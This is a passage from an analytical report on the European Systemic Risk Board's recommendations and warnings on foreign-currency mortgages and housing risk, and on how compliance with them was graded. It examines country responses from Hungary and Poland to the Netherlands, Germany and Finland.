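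The assessors sometimes reject an explanation, even from a powerful addressee. The ESRB graded the Commission's inaction on three of the four parts of the money market fund recommendation as insufficiently explained, and its action on the fourth as largely compliant. With equal weights, and ignoring small credit for reporting, that comes to about 0.19, so the Commission was materially non-compliant. A public consultation the Commission started in May 2024 touched on some of the same questions, but it did not change the grade because it had not led to concrete steps.

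The reply is convincing where the risk is absent or another measure covers it, because the risk is then small when the grade is good. It is much less convincing where the addressee lacked the power to act or the time was wrong. The explanation may be honest and correct, but the households are still just as indebted. Both situations receive the same grade, so a reader can't tell them apart without reading the detailed report.

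The overall figures have the same weakness. According to the ESRB's *Annual Report 2024*, teams completed seven assessments between April 2024 and March 2025, and most addressees were fully or largely compliant. Only the Commission, on money market funds, was graded as low as "materially non-compliant". The following year the ESRB completed three more assessments, again with mostly good grades. In one, many addressees had not acted but had sufficiently explained why. By elimination, this must be the one on a 2019 recommendation about sharing information on the branches of foreign banks. The ESRB still described compliance with every part of that recommendation as high.

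Some of the requests behind these figures were also easy to meet. In one of the seven assessments, 94% of addressees were fully compliant with a request to set up points of contact for cyber incidents. In another, all 30 countries were fully compliant with the recommendation on applying each other's macroprudential measures. The assessors graded the ECB, which was also an addressee, "sufficiently explained" because it had never used the power in question. None of these authorities had to tell voters that they could borrow less for a house. A high average across such different requests is weak evidence of whether governments comply when doing so is politically painful.

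The ESRB could fix part of this fairly easily by splitting "sufficiently explained" into two grades, one for cases where the risk is small or already covered and one for cases where the addressee had a good reason but the risk remains. Neither grade would have to count as a failure. The annual report could then state how many addressees are in the second group, which is what a finance minister or a member of parliament most needs to know.

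## The 2011 recommendation on foreign-currency lending

In the 2000s, many households in Austria and in central and eastern Europe took out mortgages in a currency they did not earn, usually euros or Swiss francs, because the interest rates were lower. The ESRB's first recommendation was about these loans (Westman 2011, *European Systemic Risk Board's first recommendation deals with foreign currency loans*). By 2015 the ESRB had given 27 of the 28 EU countries one of its two best grades for following the recommendation. But households had taken out many of the dangerous loans before the ESRB existed, so it is hard to tell how much following the recommendation helped.

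### Why borrowing in francs is risky

Suppose a Hungarian couple earns 320,000 forints a month after tax and wants to borrow 16 million forints for a flat worth 20 million. Over 20 years, a forint loan at 9% interest would cost about 144,000 forints a month, or 45% of their income. The bank also offers a loan in Swiss francs at 4%. If a franc costs 160 forints, they would owe 100,000 francs and pay about 606 francs a month, or 97,000 forints, so they choose the franc loan.

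Soon afterwards, the forint loses 30% of its value against the franc. A franc now costs 160 ÷ 0.7, or about 229 forints. The couple's debt and monthly payment therefore both rise by 43% in forints, while their salaries stay the same.

| | At signing | After a 30% fall in the forint | Same fall, and interest rises to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of one franc | 160 forints | 229 forints | 229 forints |
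| Debt | 16.0 million forints | 22.9 million forints | 22.9 million forints |
| Monthly payment | 97,000 forints | 139,000 forints | 164,000 forints |
| Share of income | 30% | 43% | 51% |

Even after the fall, the payment is slightly lower than it would have been on the forint loan, so the choice wasn't obviously foolish. But the couple now owes more than the flat is worth, so selling it wouldn't pay off the debt.

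The last column shows roughly what happened in Hungary, where banks could raise interest rates on existing loans at will and did so while the forint was falling. In Poland, Romania and Austria, contracts tied the rate to market rates, which fell during the financial crisis and offset much of the damage. Currencies can also fall by more than 30%. According to the broadcaster DW, the Romanian leu lost half its value against the franc between mid-2007 and mid-2011, which doubled franc debts when measured in lei.

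A fall in the currency hits all these borrowers at once, which makes the risk systemic. In the annex to its *Recommendation of the European Systemic Risk Board on lending in foreign currencies* (2011), the ESRB noted that banks can underestimate the danger severalfold if they measure exchange-rate risk and default risk separately and add them up. The losses can also spread to the lenders' home countries. Swedish banks had lent heavily in euros in the Baltic states. Investors feared that the Baltic currencies would fall and became reluctant to fund the Swedish banks, although the currencies held. In early 2009, Swedish state guarantees for foreign-currency debt and the central bank's dollar loans together reached about 15% of Sweden's GDP.

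### Earlier national measures

Authorities in Austria (2001), Hungary (2004 to 2008) and Latvia (2007) had warned about foreign-currency loans well before 2011. The ESRB concluded that such warnings seemed not to have curbed the lending. Some banks and borrowers may have misjudged the risk, but the board thought it more likely that banks expected a public rescue if the loans went bad everywhere at once. Warnings do little to change the behaviour of banks that expect to be rescued.

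Limits on borrowers seemed to work better. Poland introduced eligibility criteria in 2006, and Romania tightened its limits in 2008. But banks could get around national rules by lending directly from another country, and the effects faded.

Hungary went furthest, banning foreign-currency mortgages in 2010 for unhedged borrowers (those without income or insurance in the loan's currency). In July 2011 it replaced the ban with an income test that fewer than 1% of Hungarians could pass. Hungary, one of the worst-affected countries, had therefore practically closed its market to new foreign-currency mortgages two months before the ESRB adopted its recommendation.

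### Seven requests

The General Board adopted the recommendation on 21 September 2011 and published it two months later. Most of the requests concern only unhedged borrowers.

| Part | Request | Addressee | Reports due |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Make banks show borrowers how a severe currency fall and higher foreign interest rates would affect their payments; encourage banks to offer similar loans in the home currency | Supervisors and member states | June and December 2012 |
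| B | Monitor and limit the lending; allow new loans only to borrowers who could withstand such shocks; consider stricter borrower-based measures | Supervisors | December 2012 |
| C | Adopt tougher rules if these loans are causing excessive credit growth | Supervisors | December 2012 |
| D | Give banks guidelines on pricing and managing the risk | Supervisors | June and December 2012 |
| E | Make banks hold enough capital against the risk | Supervisors; the EU's banking agency, for guidelines | December 2012; December 2013 for the guidelines |
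| F | Monitor how banks fund these loans, and consider limits before the risks become excessive | Supervisors | December 2012 |
| G | Apply the rules of the borrower's country to home banks that lend there directly or through branches | Supervisors | December 2012 |

The information and creditworthiness requests were mainly about new loans. The capital and funding requests could also help banks survive losses on old ones. But the ESRB did not ask anyone to reduce or convert the debts of existing borrowers.

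### High grades and little action

The ESRB published its assessment in November 2013 and updated it in 2015 to add Croatia, the EU's banking agency and a section on economic effects. In the updated report, the ESRB (2015) graded 13 countries fully compliant, 14 largely compliant and one, Bulgaria, partially compliant.

The detailed results are less impressive. The summary table contains 196 national grades, one for each of 28 countries on each of seven parts, and 86 of these are for inaction that the assessors accepted as sufficiently explained. The Netherlands and Finland took no action on any part, but the assessors accepted every explanation and both countries were still largely compliant overall. Slovakia acted on only one part, borrower information, and was fully compliant.

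Most of these countries explained that they had very little foreign-currency lending, so their good grades are little help in judging whether the ESRB persuaded reluctant authorities to act.

Bulgaria received the lowest grade because its authorities refused to treat the euro as a foreign currency. They argued that borrowers faced no real exchange-rate risk because the Bulgarian lev was fixed to the euro. The assessors disagreed and marked Bulgaria down on borrower information, creditworthiness and risk management. Their concern was reasonable, since a peg can break and cause sudden, large losses. But Bulgaria's peg held until the country adopted the euro in January 2026, so those losses never occurred.

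France received one of only three grades for insufficiently explained inaction. The ESRB had asked authorities to encourage banks to offer loans in the home currency, and France replied that hardly anyone there borrowed in foreign currency, so banks were clearly offering home-currency loans already. The assessors rejected this answer, though it seems sensible, because the ESRB had ruled out low foreign-currency lending as an excuse for inaction on this part of the recommendation, which it saw as a first line of defence against a future boom.

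The other two such grades went to Belgium and Denmark, for not sharing information across borders. Only six countries complied with the request on cross-border lending, although addressees considered this the most relevant aim of the recommendation. They also needed a European body most for this part, because one country cannot close a loophole that runs through another. The ESRB admitted that its design was too complex, and it did not count failures on this part in the overall grades. It later set up a page on its website, *Lending in foreign currencies*, to collect the national measures.

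The main weakness of the results, as the assessors acknowledged, was that few people wanted to borrow in 2013, so the recommendation's effectiveness had "not yet been fully proven". They suggested that the ESRB might repeat the assessment once credit had recovered, but it does not appear to have published another.

### The franc's jump in January 2015

The Swiss National Bank had kept the euro from falling below 1.20 francs since 2011, but it gave up this limit on 15 January 2015. Jordan (2015), who then headed the bank, explained in *SNB monetary policy after the discontinuation of the minimum exchange rate* that it could have defended the limit only by buying rapidly growing amounts of foreign currency. The forint fell by nearly 20% against the franc immediately after the limit ended, according to Kolozsi, Banai and Vonnák (2015), who worked at Hungary's central bank.

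Most Hungarian mortgage borrowers escaped, because parliament had passed a law in November 2014 to convert their loans into forints. The Hungarian government's *Law on conversion of forex loans and fair banks enters into force* gives the fixed rate as 256.47 forints per franc. The central bank, Magyar Nemzeti Bank, offered banks €9 billion from its reserves so that they would not have to buy foreign currency on the market and weaken the forint.

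The conversion did not undo earlier losses. A household that had borrowed when a franc cost 160 forints had received 1.6 million forints for every 10,000 francs. Before any refunds from the bank, it now owed almost 2.6 million forints for every 10,000 francs it had not yet repaid. If the loan had still been in francs that January, the jump would have added roughly another half a million. Kolozsi and colleagues estimated that the same shock a few weeks or months earlier would have affected hundreds of thousands of families. About 250,000 households still had exchange-rate risk from car and personal loans, according to the Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *MNB stands ready to convert remaining household foreign currency loans into forints*.

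The ESRB deserves little credit for this escape, since it had not asked for a conversion. Hungary received its weakest grade, partially compliant, because it had no special capital charge on these loans. The conversion then removed most of the risk the charge was meant to cover.

### The lawsuits in Poland

Poland was fully compliant overall, but it has had some of the longest-lasting trouble with foreign-currency loans. Its parliament did not force a general conversion of the loans, and borrowers went to court, arguing that their contracts contained unfair terms. At the end of 2025, courts had about 171,000 cases pending, according to *Swiss Franc Mortgage Cases Decline* (2026), which cites the justice ministry. During the year, borrowers and banks filed about 94,000 new cases and courts resolved about 128,000. By mid-2025, about 40% of the franc loans were in litigation and borrowers had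 settled with their banks on another 50%.

By then the disputes had cost the banks roughly 102 billion zlotys, and Poland's central bank, Narodowy Bank Polski, expected about 30 billion more. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) nevertheless judged the legal risk "considerably reduced" and found that banks could absorb losses even in pessimistic scenarios. The capital that supervisors had required against foreign-currency loans may have helped, which would be the kind of benefit the ESRB wanted. The legal questions are not fully settled. In September 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how banks and borrowers may offset their claims after a court annuls a loan, as reported in Rzeczpospolita's *TSUE o frankowiczach. Teoria salda niezakazana, ale wybór należy do polskich sądów* (2026).

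Poland's top grade may have been justified, because the assessors were judging whether supervisors had done what the ESRB asked, and the ESRB had not asked them to fix old contracts. But anyone who used the grades in 2013 to predict where these loans would cause trouble would have wrongly worried more about Bulgaria than about Poland.

The recommendation did become relevant to some older loans, in a way its drafters probably did not expect. Romanians who had borrowed in francs in 2007 and 2008 sued their bank, and the case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-186/16* (2017). A 1993 directive requires consumer contracts to be plain and intelligible, and the judges had to decide what this meant for a loan in francs. They cited the ESRB's request on borrower information and held that a bank must tell borrowers enough to understand what a fall in their own currency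 could cost them. The directive was the legal basis, so the judges might well have reached the same result without the ESRB, but its non-binding 2011 recommendation helped them explain what banks should have told customers years earlier.

### How much the recommendation changed

Households' foreign-currency debts gradually shrank after 2011, as the ESRB reported in 2015. In Hungary, Swiss franc loans had fallen to 4.2% of household loans by March 2015.

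Most of this decline has causes other than the recommendation. Old loans shrink as people repay them. In 2011 Hungary let borrowers pay off their loans at exchange rates well below the market's, as The Orange Files' *Orbán Government Measures to Reduce Household Foreign-Currency Debt* describes, and it converted most of the rest into forints in 2015. In the Baltic states, euro loans stopped being foreign-currency loans when each country adopted the euro.

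The ESRB has a stronger case that it influenced new lending. Most addressees it surveyed said the recommendation was not relevant to them, but authorities in the countries with many unhedged borrowers called it useful. Some said it had helped them enforce existing rules or had led to new ones. These authorities have reason to be favourable, since their institutions sit on the ESRB's board. Documents provide firmer evidence in a few places. Luxembourg's financial regulator stated in a circular, *Lending in foreign currencies*, that it was implementing the recommendation, and the EU's banking agency issued the capital guidelines the ESRB had requested. But the main risk was not in Luxembourg. Hungary, Poland, Romania and Austria had introduced their main restrictions on borrowers before the recommendation, so it probably did more to keep restrictions in place there than to create them.

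A stronger test came later, when Hungary's central bank kept its main interest rate at 13% from autumn 2022 until well into 2023 while the Swiss rate stayed below 2%. The gap was much wider than the one that makes the franc loan attractive in the example above, yet franc mortgages did not return on any large scale. The recommendation may deserve some credit, but so may other factors. Hungary's strict income test predated it. A 2014 EU directive, which the Commission had proposed before the ESRB adopted its recommendation, allows such loans to consumers only on conditions such as a right to convert them, as explained in *Foreign currency loans*. Many households had also watched relatives or neighbours struggle with franc loans.

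In 2011 the ESRB saw no short-term risk of another boom in foreign-currency lending, but it argued that the reasons for such borrowing had barely changed and that demand could return. Acting then made sense, because a limit on loans that few people want meets little resistance. Low demand also made the rules easy to comply with and left the assessors with almost no new lending on which to test them. To help people who already had franc loans, the recommendation would have had to come before they signed, when the currencies of several of these countries were rising and the loans still looked cheap.

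## The housing warnings of 2016, 2019 and 2021 and how governments responded

The ESRB tried to act earlier on housing than it had on foreign-currency loans, by looking for weaknesses that could disrupt the financial system within about five years. It has sent housing warnings to 18 countries in three rounds. None of these countries had to reply, but most of the first eight did.

Housing was an obvious place to start. Dierick reports in *Residential and commercial real estate data markets and financial stability* that 12 of the 28 countries then in the EU had had a financial crisis linked to property since the 1970s.

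| Round | Published | Countries warned | Later sent a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | All except the United Kingdom |
| 2019 | September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Germany |
| 2021 | February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | None by March 2026 |

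The ESRB later issued recommendations to seven of the eight countries it had warned in 2016, six in 2019 and Austria in December 2021. The eighth, the United Kingdom, left the EU in January 2020. The ESRB considered the first round of warnings insufficient.

### How the ESRB decides whom to warn

The ESRB's *Vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors of the EEA countries* (2019) describes how assessors analyse data and then apply judgement. They first work out whether a country's housing market is expanding, close to its peak or recovering from a slump. They then score indicators from 0 to 3 in three groups: house prices, mortgage lending and household finances. The average score for each group gives a risk level of limited, low, medium or high.

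Averages can hide a serious problem, because a country with scores of 3, 3 and 0 has the same average as one with 2 on all three indicators. The assessors can therefore adjust the result using information not included in the scores, such as how many borrowers have variable-rate loans and whether banks have loosened their lending standards.

A country with a medium or high risk does not automatically receive a warning, because it may already be dealing with the risk. The assessors also judge whether its policy is appropriate, meaning it chose suitable tools at a suitable time, and sufficient, meaning the tools are strict enough. A fully sufficient policy must reduce the risk "to a large extent", and its benefits must largely exceed its costs. The ESRB admits that national authorities find this hard to quantify and often rely on expert judgement.

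Under these rules, a policy that is not fully appropriate cannot be fully sufficient. If a country's law does not allow limits on mortgages relative to income, the ESRB may rate its policy only "partially appropriate" even when the central bank has done everything in its power. The country can then receive a warning about a gap that only parliament can fill. The ESRB addressed the 2016 warnings to ministers, with a copy to the head of each national macroprudential authority, because the remedy might lie outside that authority's mandate.

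In 2016 the ESRB examined 11 countries closely and warned eight of them. It found no significant risk in Malta. Estonia and Slovakia had weaknesses, but the ESRB expected existing policies or institutions to contain them. The United Kingdom was among the eight countries warned, but the ESRB did not judge British policy because the recent vote to leave the EU had made the outlook too uncertain.

In 2019 and 2021, the ESRB sent recommendations to countries it had warned before and warnings to countries it had not. In 2019 it assessed policy in 19 countries and found it too weak in 11. The six it had already warned in 2016 got a recommendation and the other five got a warning, which Canepa (2019), in *EU watchdog sounds alarm bell on housing market in 11 countries*, called "an earlier stage of intervention". In December 2021 the recommendations went to Austria and Germany. The law does not require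 this order, but a finance minister who gets a housing warning today can reasonably expect a recommendation next time if the ESRB still finds the country's policy too weak.

### The warning to the Netherlands

On 22 September 2016, the ESRB's General Board adopted the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2016) on Dutch housing, along with seven other warnings. The Dutch finance minister had to explain to parliament what he would do about the Dutch warning.

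Dutch households owed about 219% of their yearly disposable income, one of the highest figures in the EU. About a third of existing mortgages were larger than the value of the home, and banks were still lending some buyers more than the full price. The ESRB (2019) repeated these concerns in a follow-up report on the eight countries. It feared that a shock would lead households to cut their spending, even if they kept paying their mortgages. It was less worried about Dutch banks, which had enough capital.

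Suppose a Dutch couple borrows the full €300,000 price of a flat at 2.5% interest, and prices immediately fall by 10%. They now owe €30,000 more than the flat is worth. If they repay in equal monthly instalments over 30 years, they will owe about €264,000 after five years and could clear the debt by selling the flat for €270,000. With an interest-only loan, they would still owe €300,000.

The government's defence was that it was moving borrowers from the second kind of loan to the first. The finance minister, Jeroen Dijsselbloem, replied to the warning in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Warning ESRB/2016/10* (2016). He welcomed the analysis and listed reforms already under way. New borrowers could deduct mortgage interest from their taxable income only if they repaid the loan within 30 years. The government was also gradually reducing both the deduction and the maximum loan relative to the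 value of the home.

Dijsselbloem was blunter at home. On the day the ESRB published the warning, he told parliament in *Integrale visie op de woningmarkt* (Dijsselbloem, 2016) that the analysis offered no new insights and that the government would take no additional measures. When members of his own Labour party asked whether the country was now obliged to do anything, he replied, correctly under the law, that the warning had no formal consequences and that the Netherlands did not have to take any steps (Tweede Kamer, *Wet- en regelgeving financiële markten*, 2017). The opposition party D66 wanted him to cut the tax deduction faster, but he declined.

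Dijsselbloem also told parliament that mortgage losses at the four largest Dutch banks had peaked at about 0.2% a year during the financial crisis. Such low losses are good evidence that Dutch borrowers pay their mortgages, but they do not address the concern about household spending.

By the end of 2018, household debt had fallen to 209% of income, and borrowers were paying off about two-thirds of new loans in instalments, compared with half of existing loans. The reforms were probably helping. But house prices were rising by 7.3% a year after inflation, even faster than in 2016, and the loan-to-value limit of 100% still left new buyers with no cushion if prices fell. The ESRB sent the Netherlands a recommendation in 2019.

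### What the other ministers replied

Austria objected most strongly. Lejsek (2016), in *Views of the Austrian authorities on the Warning of the ESRB*, wrote for the finance ministry that the warning was "not justified". He pointed out that Austrian households had relatively little debt, and that only about 6% of households in Vienna, where prices had risen fastest, had a mortgage. He complained that the ESRB had relied too heavily on one survey of lending standards. The survey covered just six banks, and Austria's central bank had told the ESRB to use it with caution.

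Some of this was fair, because the ESRB accepted that household debt in Austria was contained. In 2019 it also found no sign that lending standards had worsened, although many new loans were still very large relative to the home's value.

Lejsek also wrote that the ESRB had ignored new guidance to banks on mortgage lending. Austria had introduced this guidance on 23 September 2016, the day after the General Board adopted the warning. The governor of Austria's central bank sits on that board, so the authorities probably knew about the warning in advance. This may be one of the clearer cases in which a warning affected policy, but Austria could also have planned the guidance long before.

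Denmark and Luxembourg both argued that house prices reflected economic fundamentals rather than speculation. In its *Reaction to the ESRB warning* (2016), the Danish Government cited higher incomes, demographics and lower interest rates. It also wrote that gross debt was not in itself a significant risk because Danes had large pensions and other assets. The Luxembourg Ministry of Finance (2016) cited population and economic growth, and saw no imminent threat.

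The argument that low interest rates can justify high house prices holds only while rates stay low. When rates rose in 2022 and 2023, prices fell in both countries. The Danish government did accept that people with large interest-only or variable-rate loans were more exposed, and it had recently limited such lending.

Other ministers were more receptive. The Swedish Ministry of Finance (2016) agreed that house prices and household debt were causes for concern, but thought it too early to judge a new rule on repaying mortgages. Finland's finance minister took the warning seriously and was ready to do more, according to an official release reproduced by Customs Today. In *ESRB warning on medium-term vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sector*, the British chancellor, Hammond (2016), listed limits that the Bank of England had already recommended. He added that the government was giving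 the Bank powers over loans to landlords, a plan it had consulted on months before the warning.

None of these ministers announced a new measure as a response to the warning. They mostly described what their governments had already done or planned. The warnings may still have had an effect, since a minister who intends to change course may not want to admit that the ESRB prompted it. To judge the warnings' effect, outsiders have to look at what governments did next.

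### What had changed by 2019

All eight countries took or continued some action, but they often chose measures for banks over limits on borrowers.

| Country | Main steps between the warning and the 2019 assessment | ESRB's view of policy in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Created a legal power to limit mortgages, but relied on non-binding guidance | Sufficient |
| Belgium | Raised banks' capital requirements for mortgages | Partially sufficient |
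| Denmark | Restricted interest-only and variable-rate loans to heavily indebted households | Partially sufficient |
| Finland | Set a minimum capital charge for mortgages and tightened the loan-to-value cap | Partially sufficient |
| Luxembourg | Relied on bank capital, because it had no power to set binding borrower-based measures | Partially sufficient |
| Netherlands | Lowered the loan-to-value limit to 100%, as already planned | Partially sufficient |
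| Sweden | Required faster repayment from people who borrowed more than 4.5 times their income | Partially sufficient |
| United Kingdom | Raised banks' capital buffers | Sufficient |

Even where a country acted, the warning was not always the cause. Belgium's central bank had announced its plan for mortgage capital requirements in June 2016, three months before the warning, according to an ESRB opinion (2017). The plan also did little to address the ESRB's concerns about households. In 2018, repayments on almost 20% of new Belgian mortgages took more than half of the borrower's income, and more than a third of new mortgages exceeded 90% of the home's value.

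Finland's government moved slowly even though its own experts agreed with the warning. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Financial stability assessment Finland alerted to household debt* notes that the ESRB had pointed out that the authorities lacked the power to limit the size of new housing loans, and that the International Monetary Fund had reached a similar conclusion. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, wanted limits on loans relative to income, according to its *Warning issued by the European Systemic Risk Board to Finland*.

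Finland's first measure was a rule for banks. After the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21.8.2017 not to propose an implementing act* (2017) allowed it, banks that used their own risk models had to apply an average risk weight of at least 15% to mortgages from January 2018. A bank that needs capital worth 10% of its risk-weighted loans, for example, must hold at least €1.50 of capital for every €100 of mortgages. In September 2019, three years after the warning, the finance minister, Lintilä (2019), was still waiting for a working group to propose tools against excessive household debt.

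Meanwhile, some of the borrowing had moved from mortgages to loans taken out by Finnish housing companies. These companies own blocks of flats, and the households that own shares in them repay the loans. Ordinary mortgage lending was growing by about 2% a year, but total housing-related lending, which includes these loans, was growing by about 4%. A limit on mortgages alone would not apply to some of this debt.

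In its follow-up report, the ESRB reviewed the 31 weaknesses it had found in the eight countries in 2016. Of these, 20 were unchanged, eight had eased and three had got worse. Half of the improvements were in Denmark, the only one of the countries where the ESRB found that high household debt had eased. The ESRB explained that some measures might have been too loose, and that others had become less effective as prices and lending grew. It also noted that some causes, such as tax breaks for borrowers and a shortage of homes, lay outside macroprudential policy.

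In 2019 the ESRB accepted Austria's non-binding guidance as sufficient because house price growth had slowed sharply soon after the 2016 warning. By late 2021 it had downgraded its assessment of Austrian policy and sent Austria a recommendation. The ESRB may have been too generous in 2019, when Austria already had the legal power to set binding limits but had not used it.

### The Czech Republic and Germany after 2019

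The governments warned in 2019 did better, judging by the ESRB's grades in *Vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors of the EEA countries* (2022). The ESRB rated policy appropriate and sufficient in four of the five countries (the Czech Republic, France, Iceland and Norway), while Germany's still fell short.

The Czech central bank had published recommended mortgage limits for years, but banks were free to exceed them. In 2021 parliament gave the central bank the power to set binding limits on the size of mortgages relative to property value and income, and on repayments relative to income. That November the central bank announced limits that would apply from April 2022. Under one of them, most borrowers could spend no more than 45% of their after-tax income on debt repayments.

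The warning probably helped the law's supporters, but it was not the main cause of the law, because the central bank had wanted these powers long before 2019. A foreign body's warning may work best as an extra argument for people who already have a draft law.

A 2017 German law allowed the financial supervisor only to cap loans relative to property value and to set rules on repayment. Lawmakers left out the income-based limits that Germany's Financial Stability Committee had also requested. The supervisor had not used any of these powers by the ESRB's next assessment. The ESRB therefore gave German policy the same grades as in 2019, partially appropriate and partially sufficient, and sent a recommendation in December 2021.

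These two countries had the same grades in 2019 and received the same kind of message on the same day. Domestic politics seems to explain the difference between them. German house prices had also been fairly flat for a long time before the boom, which may have made a bust harder to imagine.

France replaced its recommended limits on repayments and loan length with binding ones, which took effect in January 2022. Iceland capped repayments relative to income in 2021, and Norway kept its already strict limits. Only two of the eight countries warned in the first round earned the same grades, but this is weak evidence that the second round was more effective, because the sample is tiny and some of the countries in the second round had less left to do.

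Better policy grades also didn't mean lower risk. The ESRB found that housing vulnerabilities had grown in most of the 11 countries that received warnings or recommendations in 2019, and it still rated Norway's as high. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments supported household incomes and interest rates stayed very low, so house prices kept rising although the economy had shrunk. Several authorities, including those in the Czech Republic and Norway, had relaxed mortgage limits in 2020 to help borrowers through the crisis. The ESRB considered this understandable at the time, but by late 2021 it wanted governments to consider tightening them again.

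### What rising interest rates changed

Central banks then raised interest rates quickly in 2022 and 2023 to fight inflation, and in doing so did much of what the ESRB had wanted. A household that can pay €1,000 a month for 25 years can borrow about €250,000 at 1.5% interest, but only about €200,000 at 3.5%. Higher rates therefore reduce what buyers can afford even without a new mortgage limit.

The ESRB's *Follow-up report on vulnerabilities in the residential real estate sectors* (2024) distinguishes flow risks from stock risks. Flow risks, such as fast growth in house prices and mortgage lending, had slowed or stopped in most countries, mainly because of higher interest rates and weaker demand. Stock risks, such as large existing debts and overvalued homes, had built up over many years, and the ESRB rated them the same as in 2021 in every country.

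By the second quarter of 2023, house prices were lower than a year earlier in nine countries, with the sharpest fall in Germany. Prices fell both in the Czech Republic, whose policy the ESRB considered sufficient, and in Luxembourg, whose policy it did not consider sufficient, so the falls are poor evidence of whether any country's mortgage rules worked.

The ESRB also saw that falling prices could make a country look safer than it was. Its usual scores treat slow growth as low risk, so a country in a housing crash, with no growth, would score as low risk. For this report, the ESRB replaced the flow score with a description of where each market stood, from continued expansion to downturn. Higher interest rates had also made repayments harder for people with variable-rate loans. Banks had coped well so far, and the ESRB thought only a major correction, including job losses, would cause them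 large mortgage losses.

The ESRB now considered policy appropriate and sufficient in Hungary, Liechtenstein and Slovakia, three of the five countries it had warned in 2021, and in Austria and Finland, which had received recommendations. The overall risk ratings had not changed, so these upgrades were probably due more to new measures, such as higher capital buffers and binding mortgage limits, than to the slowdown.

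Bulgaria and Croatia, the other two countries warned in 2021, got the same partial grades as before, and house prices there were still rising fast. Bulgaria's central bank then introduced binding limits on loan-to-value ratios, repayments and loan length in October 2024, almost three years after the General Board adopted the warning. Croatia's central bank did the same in July 2025.

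## The housing recommendations of 2019 and 2021 and how compliance was graded

A government must answer an ESRB recommendation, though it can ignore a warning. The ESRB sent housing recommendations to eight countries, six in June 2019 and two in December 2021. It asked five of them to strengthen their banks, and four did. But by the time the ESRB graded the eight countries' replies, only Luxembourg and Austria had introduced new binding limits on mortgages, and Austria's lasted less than three years. The ESRB still gave seven of the eight one of its two best overall grades.

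### Why the ESRB went further

The six countries that received recommendations in 2019 (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden) had all received warnings in 2016. The ESRB was mainly concerned that their households owed a lot or that mortgage lending was growing fast. It also had doubts about lending standards and whether borrowers could withstand an economic shock.

The requests differed by country. Belgium received only one, for binding mortgage limits. Finland and Luxembourg needed new laws before they could set the binding limits the ESRB wanted, so it asked them to set non-binding ones in the meantime. It asked the Netherlands to lower its 100% loan-to-value limit. It asked Denmark and Sweden to monitor their markets, and to tighten mortgage limits only if the monitoring revealed certain problems, such as many new borrowers who might not cope with a downturn.

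Germany and Austria received recommendations in December 2021 because they had not done enough about the weaknesses described in their earlier warnings, according to the ESRB (2022). Austria had the power to set binding limits but had relied on advice to banks. An International Monetary Fund report, quoted in the Unassuming Economist's *Housing Market in Austria*, found that much of the new lending did not follow that advice.

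In Germany, the ESRB saw overvalued homes and could not tell how carefully banks were lending. It asked for a loan-to-value limit and more bank capital. In a covering letter, it also asked Germany to change its law so the authorities could limit mortgages relative to income. The finance minister, Christian Lindner, resisted the loan-to-value limit. In a letter published the same day as the recommendation, he wrote that the government would simply expect banks to act "prudently", as Euronews (2022) reported.

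### Which requests governments followed

The table draws on two ESRB compliance reports, *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023) and *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024). Neither report graded changes to the legal framework, so that column shows the state of the law instead. A dash means the report has no entry of that kind.

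| Country | Legal framework | Mortgage limits | Bank capital | Wider reforms | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | – | Largely compliant, through non-binding limits | – | – | Largely compliant |
| Denmark | – | Materially non-compliant on both requests | Fully compliant | Partially compliant | Partially compliant |
| Finland | Law not changed | Non-binding: fully compliant; binding: not assessed | – | – | Fully compliant |
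| Luxembourg | Law in place | Non-binding: sufficiently explained; binding: largely compliant | – | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Netherlands | Law changed in 2023 | Insufficiently explained | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Largely compliant |
| Sweden | – | Sufficiently explained | Fully compliant | Fully compliant | Fully compliant |
| Germany | Reply due in June 2025 | Sufficiently explained on both requests | Fully compliant | – | Fully compliant |
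| Austria | – | Fully compliant | Sufficiently explained | – | Fully compliant |

Countries mostly did what the ESRB asked on bank capital but were much less willing to limit mortgages. Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Germany introduced no new limits, and Belgium and Finland chose non-binding ones.

The assessors gave good grades to wider reforms that were "going in the right direction" and would reduce vulnerabilities, without checking whether they were complete or strong enough. Sweden's list included digital planning documents, easier building permits and tax changes. The Netherlands had brought forward cuts to tax relief on mortgage interest, which Dijsselbloem had declined to do in 2016. Denmark kept its tax relief, and the assessors found its reforms limited compared with those of the other countries.

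Belgium's non-binding limits seem to have worked fairly well. Its central bank expects lenders to stay within them or explain why they have not, and large lenders must send in reports approved by their boards. The share of new loans with a high loan-to-value ratio fell materially, although Flanders abolished a generous housing tax break at about the same time, which may explain some of the fall. Loans to landlords still exceeded the central bank's tolerance in 2021. But the assessors thought Belgium had met the spirit of the request, and insisting on a binding rule would have been odd if banks were already following a non-binding one.

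Finland's top grade is harder to defend. From January 2023 its supervisor recommended that repayments on all of a borrower's loans take no more than 60% of after-tax income. Banks were to calculate those repayments using an interest rate of at least 6% for most loans and a repayment period of no more than 25 years. Under this rule, a household with €4,000 a month after tax could borrow about €372,000, almost eight times its yearly after-tax income. Banks could also exceed the limit on 15% of their new housing lending.

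The ESRB had also asked Finland for binding limits based on income, but Finland had not passed the law needed to set them. The assessors decided they could not grade this request and gave it a weight of zero, so Finland's overall grade depended entirely on the non-binding limit. A country that changed its law and then set weak limits could have received a lower grade than one that never changed its law.

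### Whether it mattered who held the power

The clearest comparison is in the Netherlands, where the central bank was responsible for the request on capital and the finance ministry for the loan-to-value limit. From January 2022, the central bank set a minimum risk weight for mortgages at banks that used their own risk models. It expected this to raise the average weight from about 8% to 13–14%, which would increase the capital those banks must hold against mortgages by roughly two-thirds. The finance ministry refused to lower the loan-to-value limit.

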